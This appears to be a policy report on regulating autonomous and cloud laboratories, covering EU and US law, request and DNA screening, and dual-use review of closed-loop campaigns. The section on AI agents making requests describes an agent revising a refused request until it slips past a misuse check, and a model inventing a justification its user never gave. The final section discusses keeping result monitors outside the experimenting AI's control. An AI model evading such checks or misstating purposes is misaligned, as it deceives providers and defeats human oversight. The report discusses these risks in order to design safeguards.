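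The EU AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has two exemptions that matter to laboratories, both in the amended text of the AI Act Explorer's *Article 2*. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on an AI system before it reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

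An optimiser that a university writes only to run its own experiments fits the first exemption. A general-purpose language model does not, because its developer built it for all kinds of work. According to Recital 25, an explanatory passage in the Act, other AI systems remain subject to the Act when people use them for research. An agent built on a general-purpose model is harder to classify, because a laboratory may have developed the agent solely for research, but the Act still covers the model inside it. A system can lose the exemption if its purpose widens, for example if a company starts using its research software to check products for sale.

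The second exemption ends when the system enters service, which under the Act includes supplying it for one's own use, so a company can't rely on having kept its system in-house. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) argues that in-house use brings a system under the Act unless its sole purpose is scientific research and development, though he calls the question open. On his reading, a drug company's dedicated laboratory agent would have a good claim to the research exemption, but a general assistant that also handled the company's legal and personnel work would not.

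The limit on real-world testing fits closed-loop laboratories poorly. The Act defines such testing as taking place outside a laboratory or simulated environment. This assumes that AI systems leave the laboratory when people start to use them, but an agent that runs laboratory equipment stays there. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on HealthManagement.org, describes a similar uncertainty in medicine and warns that developers could exploit it by deploying systems offshore or splitting a model across several systems.

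A laboratory outside the exemptions may still have only light duties. The strictest obligations apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some AI used in hiring, education and medical devices. A laboratory using an ordinary AI agent for chemistry would mainly have to help its staff understand AI. It could face much heavier duties if the AI were part of a machine's safety equipment.

### Machinery

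The EU Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It exempts machinery specially designed for research only if the machinery is meant for temporary use in laboratories. A laboratory that links several machines to work as a unit can become the legal manufacturer of the whole assembly and must then assess its safety. A laboratory can also become the manufacturer by substantially modifying a machine, even if the change is purely digital. Connecting an AI agent to a robot arm could count as a substantial modification if the arm's maker had not planned for it and the change created a hazard that needed new protective measures.

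Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, most of the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should therefore not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. For about a year and a half, however, the Machinery Regulation may apply without those AI requirements.

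The new requirements will cover certain AI "safety components". Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An AI system that stops a robot when someone comes near clearly meets the first test. An optimiser that only chooses recipes does not, because the European Union's explanatory text excludes systems that solely optimise performance or automate work. It might meet the second test, though, if a bad recipe could hurt someone. An independent interlock that made even the worst recipe harmless would weaken the case for treating the optimiser as a safety component.

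### Workplace safety

Workplace law applies to employers, unlike machinery law, which applies mainly to manufacturers. The US standard for hazardous chemicals in laboratories, 29 CFR 1910.1450, requires employers to have a written chemical hygiene plan that identifies the work needing their prior approval, and to review the plan at least once a year. The plan is therefore a natural place to record a campaign's approved limits and the people who may grant exceptions.

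In the European Union, the Chemical Agents Directive, 98/24/EC, allows a new activity with hazardous chemicals to start only after the employer has assessed the risk and put the necessary protections in place. It does not specify whether each new mixture proposed by software counts as a new activity. The sensible approach is to assess everything that the approved limits permit, including the worst combination, and to treat anything outside them as a new activity. In both jurisdictions the duty stays with the employer, whether a person or a program chose the experiment.

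Neither law contains detailed rules for a laboratory that runs itself overnight. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* recommends a formal safety case for robots that work unattended or near people. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a defined use. The evidence would include tests of the stop functions and limits on a robot's speed and contact force. The framework also calls for clear accountability when people override the system.

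### Regulated drug work

Drug regulators want evidence that a procedure works the same way every time, but a closed-loop laboratory is useful because it keeps changing what it does. How serious this conflict is depends on the stage of the work. The US rules on good laboratory practice exclude basic exploratory studies of whether a substance might be useful, so they do not cover most searches for drug candidates. They do cover safety studies for drug applications. Such a study follows an approved protocol, and the study director must sign and date every change and record the reason, which would be impractical if an agent redesigned the study every hour.

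Manufacturing rules are stricter. Companies must follow approved written procedures and justify any deviation. They must also validate the process, which means collecting evidence that it consistently yields a product of the required quality. If software then changes the process, that evidence no longer applies. A draft annex on AI in drug manufacturing, which the European Commission put out for consultation in July 2025, would bar generative AI and models that keep learning during use from critical manufacturing applications.

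The international guideline ICH Q8 offers some flexibility through the "design space", a range of conditions within which a manufacturer has shown that quality is assured. Once regulators approve the range, movement within it doesn't count as a change to the process. Approved limits for a closed-loop system could work the same way, provided that the evidence covers combinations of conditions, not just each one separately. A simpler option is to use the closed loop only to find a good process, then freeze the recipe and software version and validate the result in the usual way, though the process can't adapt after that.

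### The Genesis Mission and NIST's standards

The Genesis Mission is the US government's programme to speed up science with AI. Its centrepiece is a closed-loop experimentation platform that will power robotic laboratories, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). The executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), gave the Secretary of Energy 240 days, until 22 July 2026, to review robotic laboratories at federal research facilities and the technical and operational standards they need. It also requires the Secretary to vet users, set cybersecurity rules for outside collaborators, and decide who owns inventions from AI-directed experiments.

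Ownership of inventions may be hard to establish. Tobias and Wahab explain that the major patent offices accept only people as inventors, and that a person who just gave the system a goal and some limits may not have contributed enough to qualify.

The order covers federal resources and the people who use them, so a private laboratory that takes no part in the programme has no duties under it. The Secretary must report every year on the platform's capabilities, partnerships and research outcomes. The report does not have to cover accidents, or how many of the platform's findings held up when someone repeated the experiment. Including both would make it much more useful for judging whether the laboratories are safe and reliable.

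The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on a different problem, that equipment from different makers rarely works together. NIST's *Development of Standards to Support a Modular and Autonomous Laboratory Ecosystem* sets out four areas of work: a family of sample holders that many instruments could accept, common ways to control instruments, shared data formats, and an interface that would let one algorithm run different laboratories. In September 2025 NIST was still developing precursor standards, using its own robotic platform for porous crystals called metal-organic frameworks.

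This could make approval easier to enforce, though it doesn't determine who should approve an experiment. For example, if every sample holder had a standard digital description of the temperatures it tolerates, a checking program could block any attempt to heat a holder beyond those temperatures.

### Proposals for governance

Funders can act fastest, because they can attach conditions to their money without waiting for legislation. The Genesis order already does something similar by making access depend on vetting and security rules. But funders can't impose conditions on laboratories that don't need their money. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that Lila Sciences has raised roughly half a billion dollars for robotic laboratories and that Periodic Labs raised $300 million in its first round.

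Accreditation could reach private laboratories too, if customers and insurers required it. An independent body would inspect a laboratory and certify it for defined kinds of work, as accreditation bodies already do for testing laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues discuss a related proposal for a security consortium of cloud laboratories, modelled on the self-regulation of gene-synthesis companies. A consortium has the expertise to write good rules, but its members would be regulating themselves and could set entry requirements that keep out competitors. An accreditation certificate would have to name the AI model versions it covers and lapse when they change, which could mean a new inspection every few months.

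Tobias and Wahab support technical standards for safeguards, and possibly a legal mandate, once the safeguards are proven to have a clear benefit. This order is reasonable, but standards take time. The European Union had planned to apply its high-risk AI rules from August 2026 but postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the supporting standards were late. However, a standard that arrives too early can commit laboratories to a design that soon looks outdated.

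Incident reporting would help laboratories learn from each other's mistakes. Tobias and Wahab want operators to inform the authorities of any sign of malicious behaviour by an AI system. A broader scheme would also cover accidents and near misses. US employers must already report deaths and severe injuries to the workplace safety regulator, but there may be no public record when a robot mixes the wrong chemicals and hurts nobody.

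Operators have reasons to resist reporting, since a report could drive away customers or help someone sue them. They would also need to know what counts as an incident. A regulator that received a report of every request the Toronto system refused would learn very little. Reporting only events that got past at least one safeguard would be better. Confidential reporting, which US aviation has used since the 1970s, would ease some of the operators' fears.

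Only new law, of all the proposals, could bind every laboratory within a country. California's Senate Bill 53 is a partial precedent. As Pistillo notes, it requires large AI developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. Legislators could place a similar duty on laboratories that let software direct hazardous work. Tobias and Wahab warn that a single high-profile failure could provoke a reaction against the whole field, so modest rules now might prevent harsher ones later. However, legislators may misjudge the burden. The European Union admitted in its 2026 amendments that complying with the AI Act had taken more effort than expected.

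Heavy rules could also favour large companies. Tobias and Wahab put the equipment for a typical laboratory at about $800,000, while a basic open-source liquid-handling robot costs around $400. If compliance cost a fixed $100,000, it would add an eighth to the typical laboratory's equipment bill and probably end a project built around the $400 robot. A company with fifty laboratories could spread much of the cost across them. King fears that AI scientists will concentrate scientific power, and expensive rules would concentrate it further.

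The AI Act relaxes some of its duties for smaller companies, but size is a poor guide to danger in a laboratory, because a small firm's experiments can also cause a serious explosion. It would be fairer to base the rules on the hazard, so that a start-up and a multinational doing the same dangerous work would have the same duties.

Strict rules might also drive work abroad, particularly with cloud laboratories, because a customer can move an experiment to another country by sending the instructions to a different address. The AI Act limits this to some extent by covering foreign providers and users when a system's output is used in the EU. Workplace rules, however, generally protect only people where the machines are. Funders and customers can partly make up for this by requiring the same safeguards wherever their experiments run.

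## Screening requests before an experiment runs

A cloud laboratory's customer may live in another country and never meet the people who run the machines. Approved limits protect staff and equipment from a dangerous experiment, but a provider can't tell from them whether the customer might use the result to hurt someone. This concern arises with dual-use research, legitimate research whose methods, materials or results someone could also use to cause serious harm. Before the machines start, a provider can check who the customer is, what materials the work requires and what the whole protocol is for. Companies that make DNA to order have checked customers and materials for years, but software for checking whole protocols is still experimental.

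### Checking the customer

Customer screening means checking who is asking for an experiment or material, and why, before supplying it. A new user generally has to give personal details, an academic or commercial affiliation and payment information, according to *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025), a case study by researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It is unclear how far providers can verify these details. The researchers expect such checks to hinder individuals and small groups more than governments.

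Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Anti-money-laundering rules require them to verify each customer's identity, refuse people on sanctions lists and watch for suspicious transactions. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose a three-tier version for AI tools that design proteins and other biological molecules:

- **Institutional approval.** Researchers apply through their university, company or institute, which confirms their identity and vouches for the proposed use. The tool's host decides which institutions to trust, sets stricter conditions for riskier tools, and refuses anyone on government exclusion lists.
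- **Output screening.** Software compares each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions. A match leads to questions and perhaps a temporary hold, but not to an automatic refusal.
- **Monitoring over time.** Software tracks whether a user's activity still fits the declared research. When enough small discrepancies accumulate, a person reviews the account before anyone suspends it.

What a match means depends on the declared purpose. A researcher working on an influenza vaccine has a good reason to generate sequences that resemble viral proteins, but the same output from someone who declared a study of mitochondrial genomes would need an explanation.

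A cloud laboratory could adopt most of this scheme, applying it to orders and protocols instead of software outputs. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that it gives limited protection against a state using a front institution or a trusted researcher who misuses access slowly. They see it mainly as a deterrent to people acting alone. Their paper reports no trial of the scheme, so its effect on misuse and on honest users is still a matter of judgement.

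### Checking the materials

At a DNA-synthesis company, software compares each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a sequence of concern, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack describes this procedure from inside the industry in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Checking the material also requires checking the customer, because a sequence that is routine for a vaccine laboratory may make no sense for a detergent company.

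Comparing sequences with a database works best for threats that someone has already catalogued. A US standard was due to change on 13 October 2026 so that providers would also have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble anything on a government list. On 2 October, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared. Feldman and colleagues argue that current tools can't reliably predict whether a new sequence will be harmful. If they are right, the software can't fully meet a standard based on function even with good guidance, and providers will have to refer many uncertain cases to people.

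Customers of a cloud laboratory may send their own samples, have another company deliver materials, or use the laboratory's stock, so screening has to cover all three sources. DNA databases don't cover chemicals, so for those a provider can start with the lists of toxins and weapons precursors that governments maintain for export control.

### Checking the whole protocol

A list of materials reveals little about a project's purpose. Most hazardous materials have ordinary uses, and almost every experiment involves weighing, heating, diluting and measuring. Projects differ in how the steps fit together, what they act on, and which property the customer wants to change. A reviewer who approves one step or one order at a time never sees these differences, and neither do colleagues who review orders for the same project months apart without a shared record.

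A few developers have begun to build software that screens whole protocols. *OmnyraCloud*, by Mathew, presents a screener that uses a language model to analyse machine-readable laboratory protocols in five stages. A prototype by Gault applies ten fixed checks, including where the materials came from, whether the facility suits the work, what information is missing and what happens to the waste. It then flags particular steps and queues the request for human review. Gault describes this as early triage and leaves the decision to people. Neither project has been peer reviewed, and Gault's prototype comes with only eight example protocols, so it is too early to know how such software would perform on a provider's real requests.

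A closed-loop campaign is harder to screen than a fixed protocol because most of its experiments don't exist when the customer makes the request. But the provider can examine the goal, which is the number the software is set to raise or lower. This number may be the clearest evidence of purpose in the request, since a campaign that measures toxicity to find safer medicines may use the same instruments as one with a harmful aim. The provider can screen the goal together with the approved limits by considering the most harmful thing the software could make or learn within those limits.

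One review at the start is not enough. Brockmann and colleagues note that many cloud laboratories let customers see data in near-real time and adjust the experiment as it runs. A change to the goal, the materials or the measured property should therefore go back to the reviewer. Some dangers will appear only in the findings, so the findings need a separate review.

### When an AI agent makes the request

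These checks assume a customer who can take responsibility for the request, but the sender may be an AI research agent acting for someone else. The provider then has to identify the person or organisation behind the agent and confirm that they authorised this particular work, because a valid account key shows only that the agent had access to the account.

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend verifiable identities for agents and signed delegations of authority, in addition to short-lived permissions. For a cloud laboratory, a signed authorisation could name the responsible scientist, the project, the permitted materials and an expiry date. The laboratory's software could then reject any request outside those terms. The signature would show who authorised the request, but the provider would still have to judge its purpose.

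An agent's account of an experiment's purpose is weak evidence. A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any experiment, and it may fill in a plausible reason that its user never gave, even without intent to deceive. Reviewers should ask the named scientist instead.

The Toronto laboratory's programs refused requests only to enforce ordinary working limits. Refusals for possible misuse also need different handling, because an agent could defeat the check by revising a request until it passed, even if nobody had told it to. After a serious refusal, the provider should pause the project and explain the reason to the responsible person instead of the agent. It should also group requests by the person or organisation behind them, because an agent can send far more requests than any reviewer could assess one by one.

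### Practice at cloud laboratories and the proposed consortium

The US research organisation RAND identified 15 cloud laboratory organisations worldwide in its survey *Documenting cloud labs and examining how remotely operated automated laboratories could enable bad actors* (2025), according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *no there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*. A few months earlier, Jeffrey Lee and Barbara Del Castello called in a RAND commentary for cloud laboratories to standardise their biosecurity measures. Brockmann and colleagues report that such articles and media coverage led at least some providers to screen the types of experiments customers request. But in July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues still described screening between digital design and physical execution as largely voluntary.

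The proposed security consortium of cloud laboratories would combine customer screening with shared rules, much as members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium follow a common protocol for screening sequences and customers. Agreement should be easier to reach now, among a small number of laboratories, than after dozens of companies have built incompatible systems.

Experience with DNA synthesis suggests that a consortium would not be enough. Gammack calls the existing arrangement largely an honour system. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing one, so a company that skips it may win business from those that screen. A consortium can expel such a company but can't stop it from trading.

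Members could also share the names of customers they have refused, as Feldman and colleagues suggest for providers of AI design tools. A refused customer then couldn't simply move to the next provider. However, a mistaken entry would shut an honest researcher out of every member laboratory. The proposal leaves appeals to each provider, but a researcher on a shared list needs one place to challenge the entry and a decision that binds every member.

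### Export controls

Governments have traditionally used export controls to keep weapons-related goods and knowledge from spreading. The Australia Group, an informal group of 43 participants that includes the EU and all its member states, maintains common lists of pathogens, toxins, chemical precursors and equipment. Exporters in participating countries need a licence for listed items. Brockmann and colleagues followed the steps of using a cloud laboratory, from the contract to the return of results, to find out where these controls might apply:

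| What crosses the border | Example | How the controls may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Physical goods | A sample sent to the laboratory, or a product sent back | The sender needs a licence for listed items, and for unlisted ones if it knows, or the authorities have warned it, that they may serve a weapons programme |
| Technical data | Coded instructions or experimental results | Depends on whether the information is required for a controlled purpose; basic research and public information are generally exempt |
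| Software | Analysis tools that customers use through a website | Countries disagree over whether remote access counts as an export |
| Technical assistance | Advice from laboratory staff on designing an experiment | May require a licence, depending on the case |

Export controls fit cloud laboratories poorly because the customer and the laboratory may exchange only data. Most of a cloud laboratory's results also come from early-stage research, so the exemption for basic science could cover them. The rule on unlisted goods helps only if the exporter or the authorities already suspect something, and a start-up may have nobody trained to notice. Beyond listed materials, Brockmann and colleagues find few warning signs that a company could use.

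Automation helps investigators after an experiment, because the laboratory records every action and all the data. But many countries impose criminal penalties only if they prove that the exporter intended the violation, which is difficult when people did little more than submit code. Brockmann and colleagues want governments to keep assessing cloud laboratories, write guidance for them and contact them directly about their obligations. Direct contact would also make it harder for a company to claim it didn't know the rules.

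### Rules on synthetic DNA

Screening rules are more advanced for nucleic acids (DNA and RNA). *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins the US history in 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed that the technology could be misused. It describes the steps that companies and the government took afterwards as reactive.

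On 5 November 2026 the US government made screening a requirement for research it funds. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) relays a report in *Science* that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesis machines from officially approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, until October 2027.

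Drew Endy of Stanford University said the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. He also questioned whether NIST, which must implement the policy, will receive enough money to do so in time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy too, but found some key wording vague and expected a heavy workload for institutions' biosafety officers.

The U.S. DNA screening policy does not cover researchers without federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could close this gap with existing legislative text. One bill from January 2026, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene-synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology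 Security Framework*. The bill would also create a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools. California has been considering its own bill, though Gammack warns that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer.

In October 2024, the UK government published guidance that asked providers to screen but did not require them to. The European Commission proposed binding requirements in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

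Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) find in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many providers elsewhere, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that US requirements could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies will want access to American customers. The November policy gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but its effect will depend on how much of their business comes from federally funded research.

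These rules cover the supply of DNA and the machines that make it. They can affect a cloud laboratory as a buyer or seller, but screening of its other protocols remains largely voluntary.

### How much cloud laboratories add to the risk

Hands-on skill has long limited who can do advanced biology. Some people fear that a cloud laboratory will provide this skill to anyone who can describe an experiment. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues point out that automation makes misuse easier as well as legitimate research. AI may also make experiments easier to plan. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents and found that they could begin to use specialised biological software. This could reduce the expertise a user needs, although it is still far from completing an experiment.

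An Effective Altruism Forum post names only three main commercial cloud laboratories in biology (Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo) and disputes a podcast guest's claim that there are "dozens, maybe a hundred" cloud laboratories. It argues that most of the 15 organisations in RAND's survey run private platforms that outside scientists couldn't use. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year, and both Emerald and Ginkgo have their own software for specifying experiments. New customers have to work with the provider's staff to adapt a protocol, so experts would question anyone with a suspicious project.

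The post describes contract research organisations, where people carry out experiments for clients, as a greater concern than cloud laboratories for specialised work in small quantities. Such work suits human staff better than robots built for thousands of similar runs. It still says someone could use a cloud laboratory to generate hazardous data, and it supports building safeguards now.

Brockmann and colleagues likewise think a cloud laboratory could help with only part of a weapons programme. Its users would still need practical experience to define an experiment properly and anticipate failures, and a large production run would probably attract attention. The GPT-5 campaign at Ginkgo supports the point about experience, because it relied heavily on skilled staff.

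A randomised trial gives some direct evidence on practical skill. In *Measuring mid-2025 LLM-assistance on novice performance in biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices laboratory tasks modelled on a virology workflow. One group could use language models from mid-2025, while the other relied on the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the language-model group completed the workflow, which was the primary outcome, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

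The trial had too few successes to show whether the models helped. A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6 points in favour of the models. A later analysis by Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks and estimated that people with a model were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. Its 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a moderate disadvantage, no effect and more than a doubling. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training, or about newer models. As of October 2026, there appeared to be no comparable laboratory trial of models released that year.

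The trial is only indirect evidence about cloud laboratories, because its participants did the work by hand. About one in 17 finished, which suggests that practical skill is a barrier and that the language models of 2025 did not remove it. Robots might reduce that barrier more than advice can. At present, however, they do so mainly for repetitive work, and they are expensive and need expert staff, so cloud laboratories probably add little to the overall risk.

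Conversations with staff now act as an informal screen. That could change quickly if providers make their services cheap and easy to use without speaking to anyone, so a provider should have a formal screen in place before it automates those conversations. Contract research organisations need equivalent checks, because the danger depends more on the work and the client than on whether a person or a robot does the experiment.

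### False alarms, confidentiality and access

Harmful requests are presumably very rare, so most alarms will be false even if the screening software is good. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 requests in a year and one has a harmful purpose. The software catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. It will flag about 1,000 legitimate requests, and the probability that any particular flag is correct is

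0.9 / (0.9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.0009

or less than one in a thousand. At two hours each, the reviews would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

Comparing each flagged request with the customer's declared purpose would reduce false alarms. If this step cleared 95% of the legitimate requests but also 20% of the harmful ones, about 50 false alarms would remain, and the probability that a remaining flagged request is harmful would rise to about one in 70. However, the chance of catching the harmful request would fall from 90% to 72%. These figures are illustrative, but reducing false alarms this way does risk clearing harmful requests. Because most flagged requests would still be legitimate, a flag should lead to a question for the customer rather than an accusation.

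Providers need realistic tests to learn their own error rates. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. They want more than 80% of companies that supply synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. They also want public disclosures not to reveal which providers are weakest. Detailed test results should therefore go to the provider and its overseers, while the public sees totals for the industry.

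Protocol screening also exposes confidential work. A full protocol may contain a company's trade secrets or an academic's unpublished idea, and cloud laboratories already store data that Brockmann and colleagues regard as a possible target for cyberattacks. Screening gives more people access to this material, perhaps including another company, since Hopkins recommends expanding the third-party screening industry. A provider can limit the exposure by running the software on its own systems and sending outside experts only the parts they need. Deleting records quickly would protect customers further, but would prevent reviewers from seeing how a project develops. The contract should specify how long the provider keeps screening records and who may read them.

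Legitimate users without an institution could lose the most from screening. Feldman and colleagues would let a university or company sponsor an independent researcher, check the proposed work and take responsibility for it. They treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a possible sign of risk. A refusal is weak evidence of risk, because a university may also say no to avoid liability or paperwork, or because nobody there knows the applicant. Start-ups, community laboratories and universities in poorer countries may also struggle to get access if providers trust only institutions with a formal biosafety committee.

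Screening would be fairer if its requirements increased with the hazard of the experiment. A customer who wants to measure the strength of a harmless plastic might need only a verified identity and a means of payment. Work with a listed pathogen would require an institution with suitable facilities and oversight. In between, an independent biosafety expert could review the project of someone who has no sponsor. Monrad and colleagues include low-cost, low-friction access for legitimate customers among their targets. Providers can monitor access by comparing waiting times and refusal rates between affiliated and unaffiliated customers for work of similar hazard.

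## Reviewing results that could be misused

Dual-use review has the same difficulty with closed loops as request screening does. A committee usually approves the experiments described in a proposal, but a closed loop chooses most of its experiments after approval. When the GPT-5 campaign began, for example, nobody could have listed the reagents the model would later suggest. That campaign made a harmless protein, but a loop working on something more sensitive could reach a worrying result through small steps that all fall within the approved limits.

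Ferreira da Silva and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that existing policy did not address the dual-use concerns raised by capable AI models and remotely accessible laboratories. That month, the US government replaced its main dual-use policy with one that addresses part of the problem.

### The US policy of May 2024

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) applied to two categories of federally funded life sciences research. Research fell into Category 1 if it used a listed pathogen or toxin, if experts could reasonably expect one of nine outcomes (such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or resists treatment), and if the institution or the funder judged that someone could misuse the results to cause serious harm with little or no modification. Category 2 covered work likely to enhance a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or to bring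 back an extinct one. An outcome counted as reasonably expected if experts gave it a non-trivial likelihood, even if they were far from sure of it.

The principal investigator, the scientist leading the project, first had to assess the work for problems, both before applying for money and throughout the research. A committee of at least five people at the institution then confirmed or rejected the assessment. The committee had 30 days to inform the funder, and the institution had 90 days to send a plan for reducing the risk. Category 2 proposals also went to a panel at the responsible government department. If a concern first appeared during the experiments, the investigator had to stop, notify the institution and the funder, and wait for approval.

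The policy therefore allowed for surprises but relied on the investigator to spot them. Unlike someone who carries out every experiment by hand, the head of a closed-loop laboratory may not see an important result when it arrives. At PoLARIS's pace, a system could run more than 87,000 experiments between the annual progress reports that Category 1 required.

There were already doubts about how well such review worked. The libertarian US magazine Reason (2025) reported that the federal panel set up under an earlier policy reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. This could mean that few proposals were dangerous or that few of the dangerous ones reached the panel. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) found doubts among biosafety staff about whether the 2024 policy was clear and workable.

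### What is in force now

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. The order also called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the replacement took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, is now the governing policy:

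| | May 2024 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Listed pathogens and toxins, plus pathogens with pandemic potential | Any harmful biological agent or biologically derived toxin |
| Most dangerous work | Could go ahead if the funder accepted the benefits and safeguards | No federal funding |
| Work that might qualify as dangerous | Review by the institution and funder, and sometimes a department | Review by one independent federal body, normally within 90 days |
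| Concern found during a project | Stop, notify and wait for approval | Stop at once, and notify within 24 hours if the work may be in the banned category |

The ban covers research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. Because it covers research that achieves such an outcome, a closed-loop campaign with an innocent goal can fall under the ban through its results. Investigators and institutions that fail to recognise and report such a result may lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* adds that false certifications could expose them to claims under the False Claims Act, which the government uses against people who obtain its money dishonestly.

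The policy doesn't specify whether the 24 hours begin when an instrument records the result or when a person reads it. A laboratory that leaves a loop running over the weekend should plan for the earlier time, so it needs a way to detect worrying results when no staff are present.

Some of the new system may not exist yet. The independent review body was due by 18 October 2026 and guidance from the funding agencies by 17 November, but as of November neither appeared to have been publicly announced. Until both are in place, the 2025 order continues to suspend work that might qualify as dangerous. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main US funder of medical research, confirms that projects NIH has already flagged remain paused. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

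*美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a feature on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that 40 projects have been paused, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing supporter of stricter oversight, who thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. The policy's effect depends largely on how agencies interpret phrases such as "substantial risk", which a closed-loop laboratory can't turn into a software rule without guidance.

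The policy also leaves out much of what closed-loop laboratories do, including ordinary chemistry. It does not ban purely computational research, even if that research designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous design. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will set up a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, which is much weaker than a rule.

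Companies without federal money are only encouraged to follow the policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that federal policy generally covers privately funded research only when the research uses listed agents and toxins. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must also check their privately funded work and report each year any that might qualify as dangerous.

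### The German approach

Germany's system is broader but has less force. In 2014 the country's main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, published recommendations on research that could be misused. The recommendations apply to every discipline, so they cover a chemistry campaign or an AI research agent that only analyses data. Many universities and institutes have since set up committees that advise researchers on such risks.

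The recommendations rely mainly on self-regulation. A researcher who sees no problem may never approach a committee, and the committees generally give advice instead of permission. German laws on pathogens, genetic engineering and exports apply separately. A closed-loop laboratory in either country could usefully review research in every field for possible misuse, as in Germany, and require an immediate halt when a serious concern appears, as in the United States.

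### A review procedure for campaigns

Neither country's system explains how to monitor thousands of results as they arrive. Clinical trials offer a better model. In many, an independent committee reviews the data during the trial and can recommend stopping it if patients are being harmed. Rock-Torcivia's *NIH proposes one safety-monitoring standard for all its clinical research* describes a draft policy of November 2026 that would require a monitoring plan for every clinical study NIH supports and make independent monitoring depend on the risk. A closed-loop laboratory could do the same, with a short plan for a campaign on food colourings and independent monitoring for one on toxins.

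The plan should name the worrying outcomes before the campaign starts. For biology, the seven outcomes in the US policy are a reasonable starting point. A chemistry team might include toxicity far above what its goal requires. Each outcome needs a trigger that software can check, made up of a measurement and a threshold. Someone outside the project should help write the list, since a team that hopes for a striking result may not want to define it as a problem. The detailed version should stay confidential, because it could show a malicious reader what to look for.

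During the campaign, a separate program compares every result with the triggers. Like an interlock, this program must be beyond the control of the AI system that chooses the experiments. Before the machines make a recipe, the program can also use the optimiser's forecasts to hold it back if it seems likely to cross a threshold. This is valuable because, if the worrying property tends to rise along with the one the optimiser is maximising, dangerous results will become more common as the campaign proceeds.

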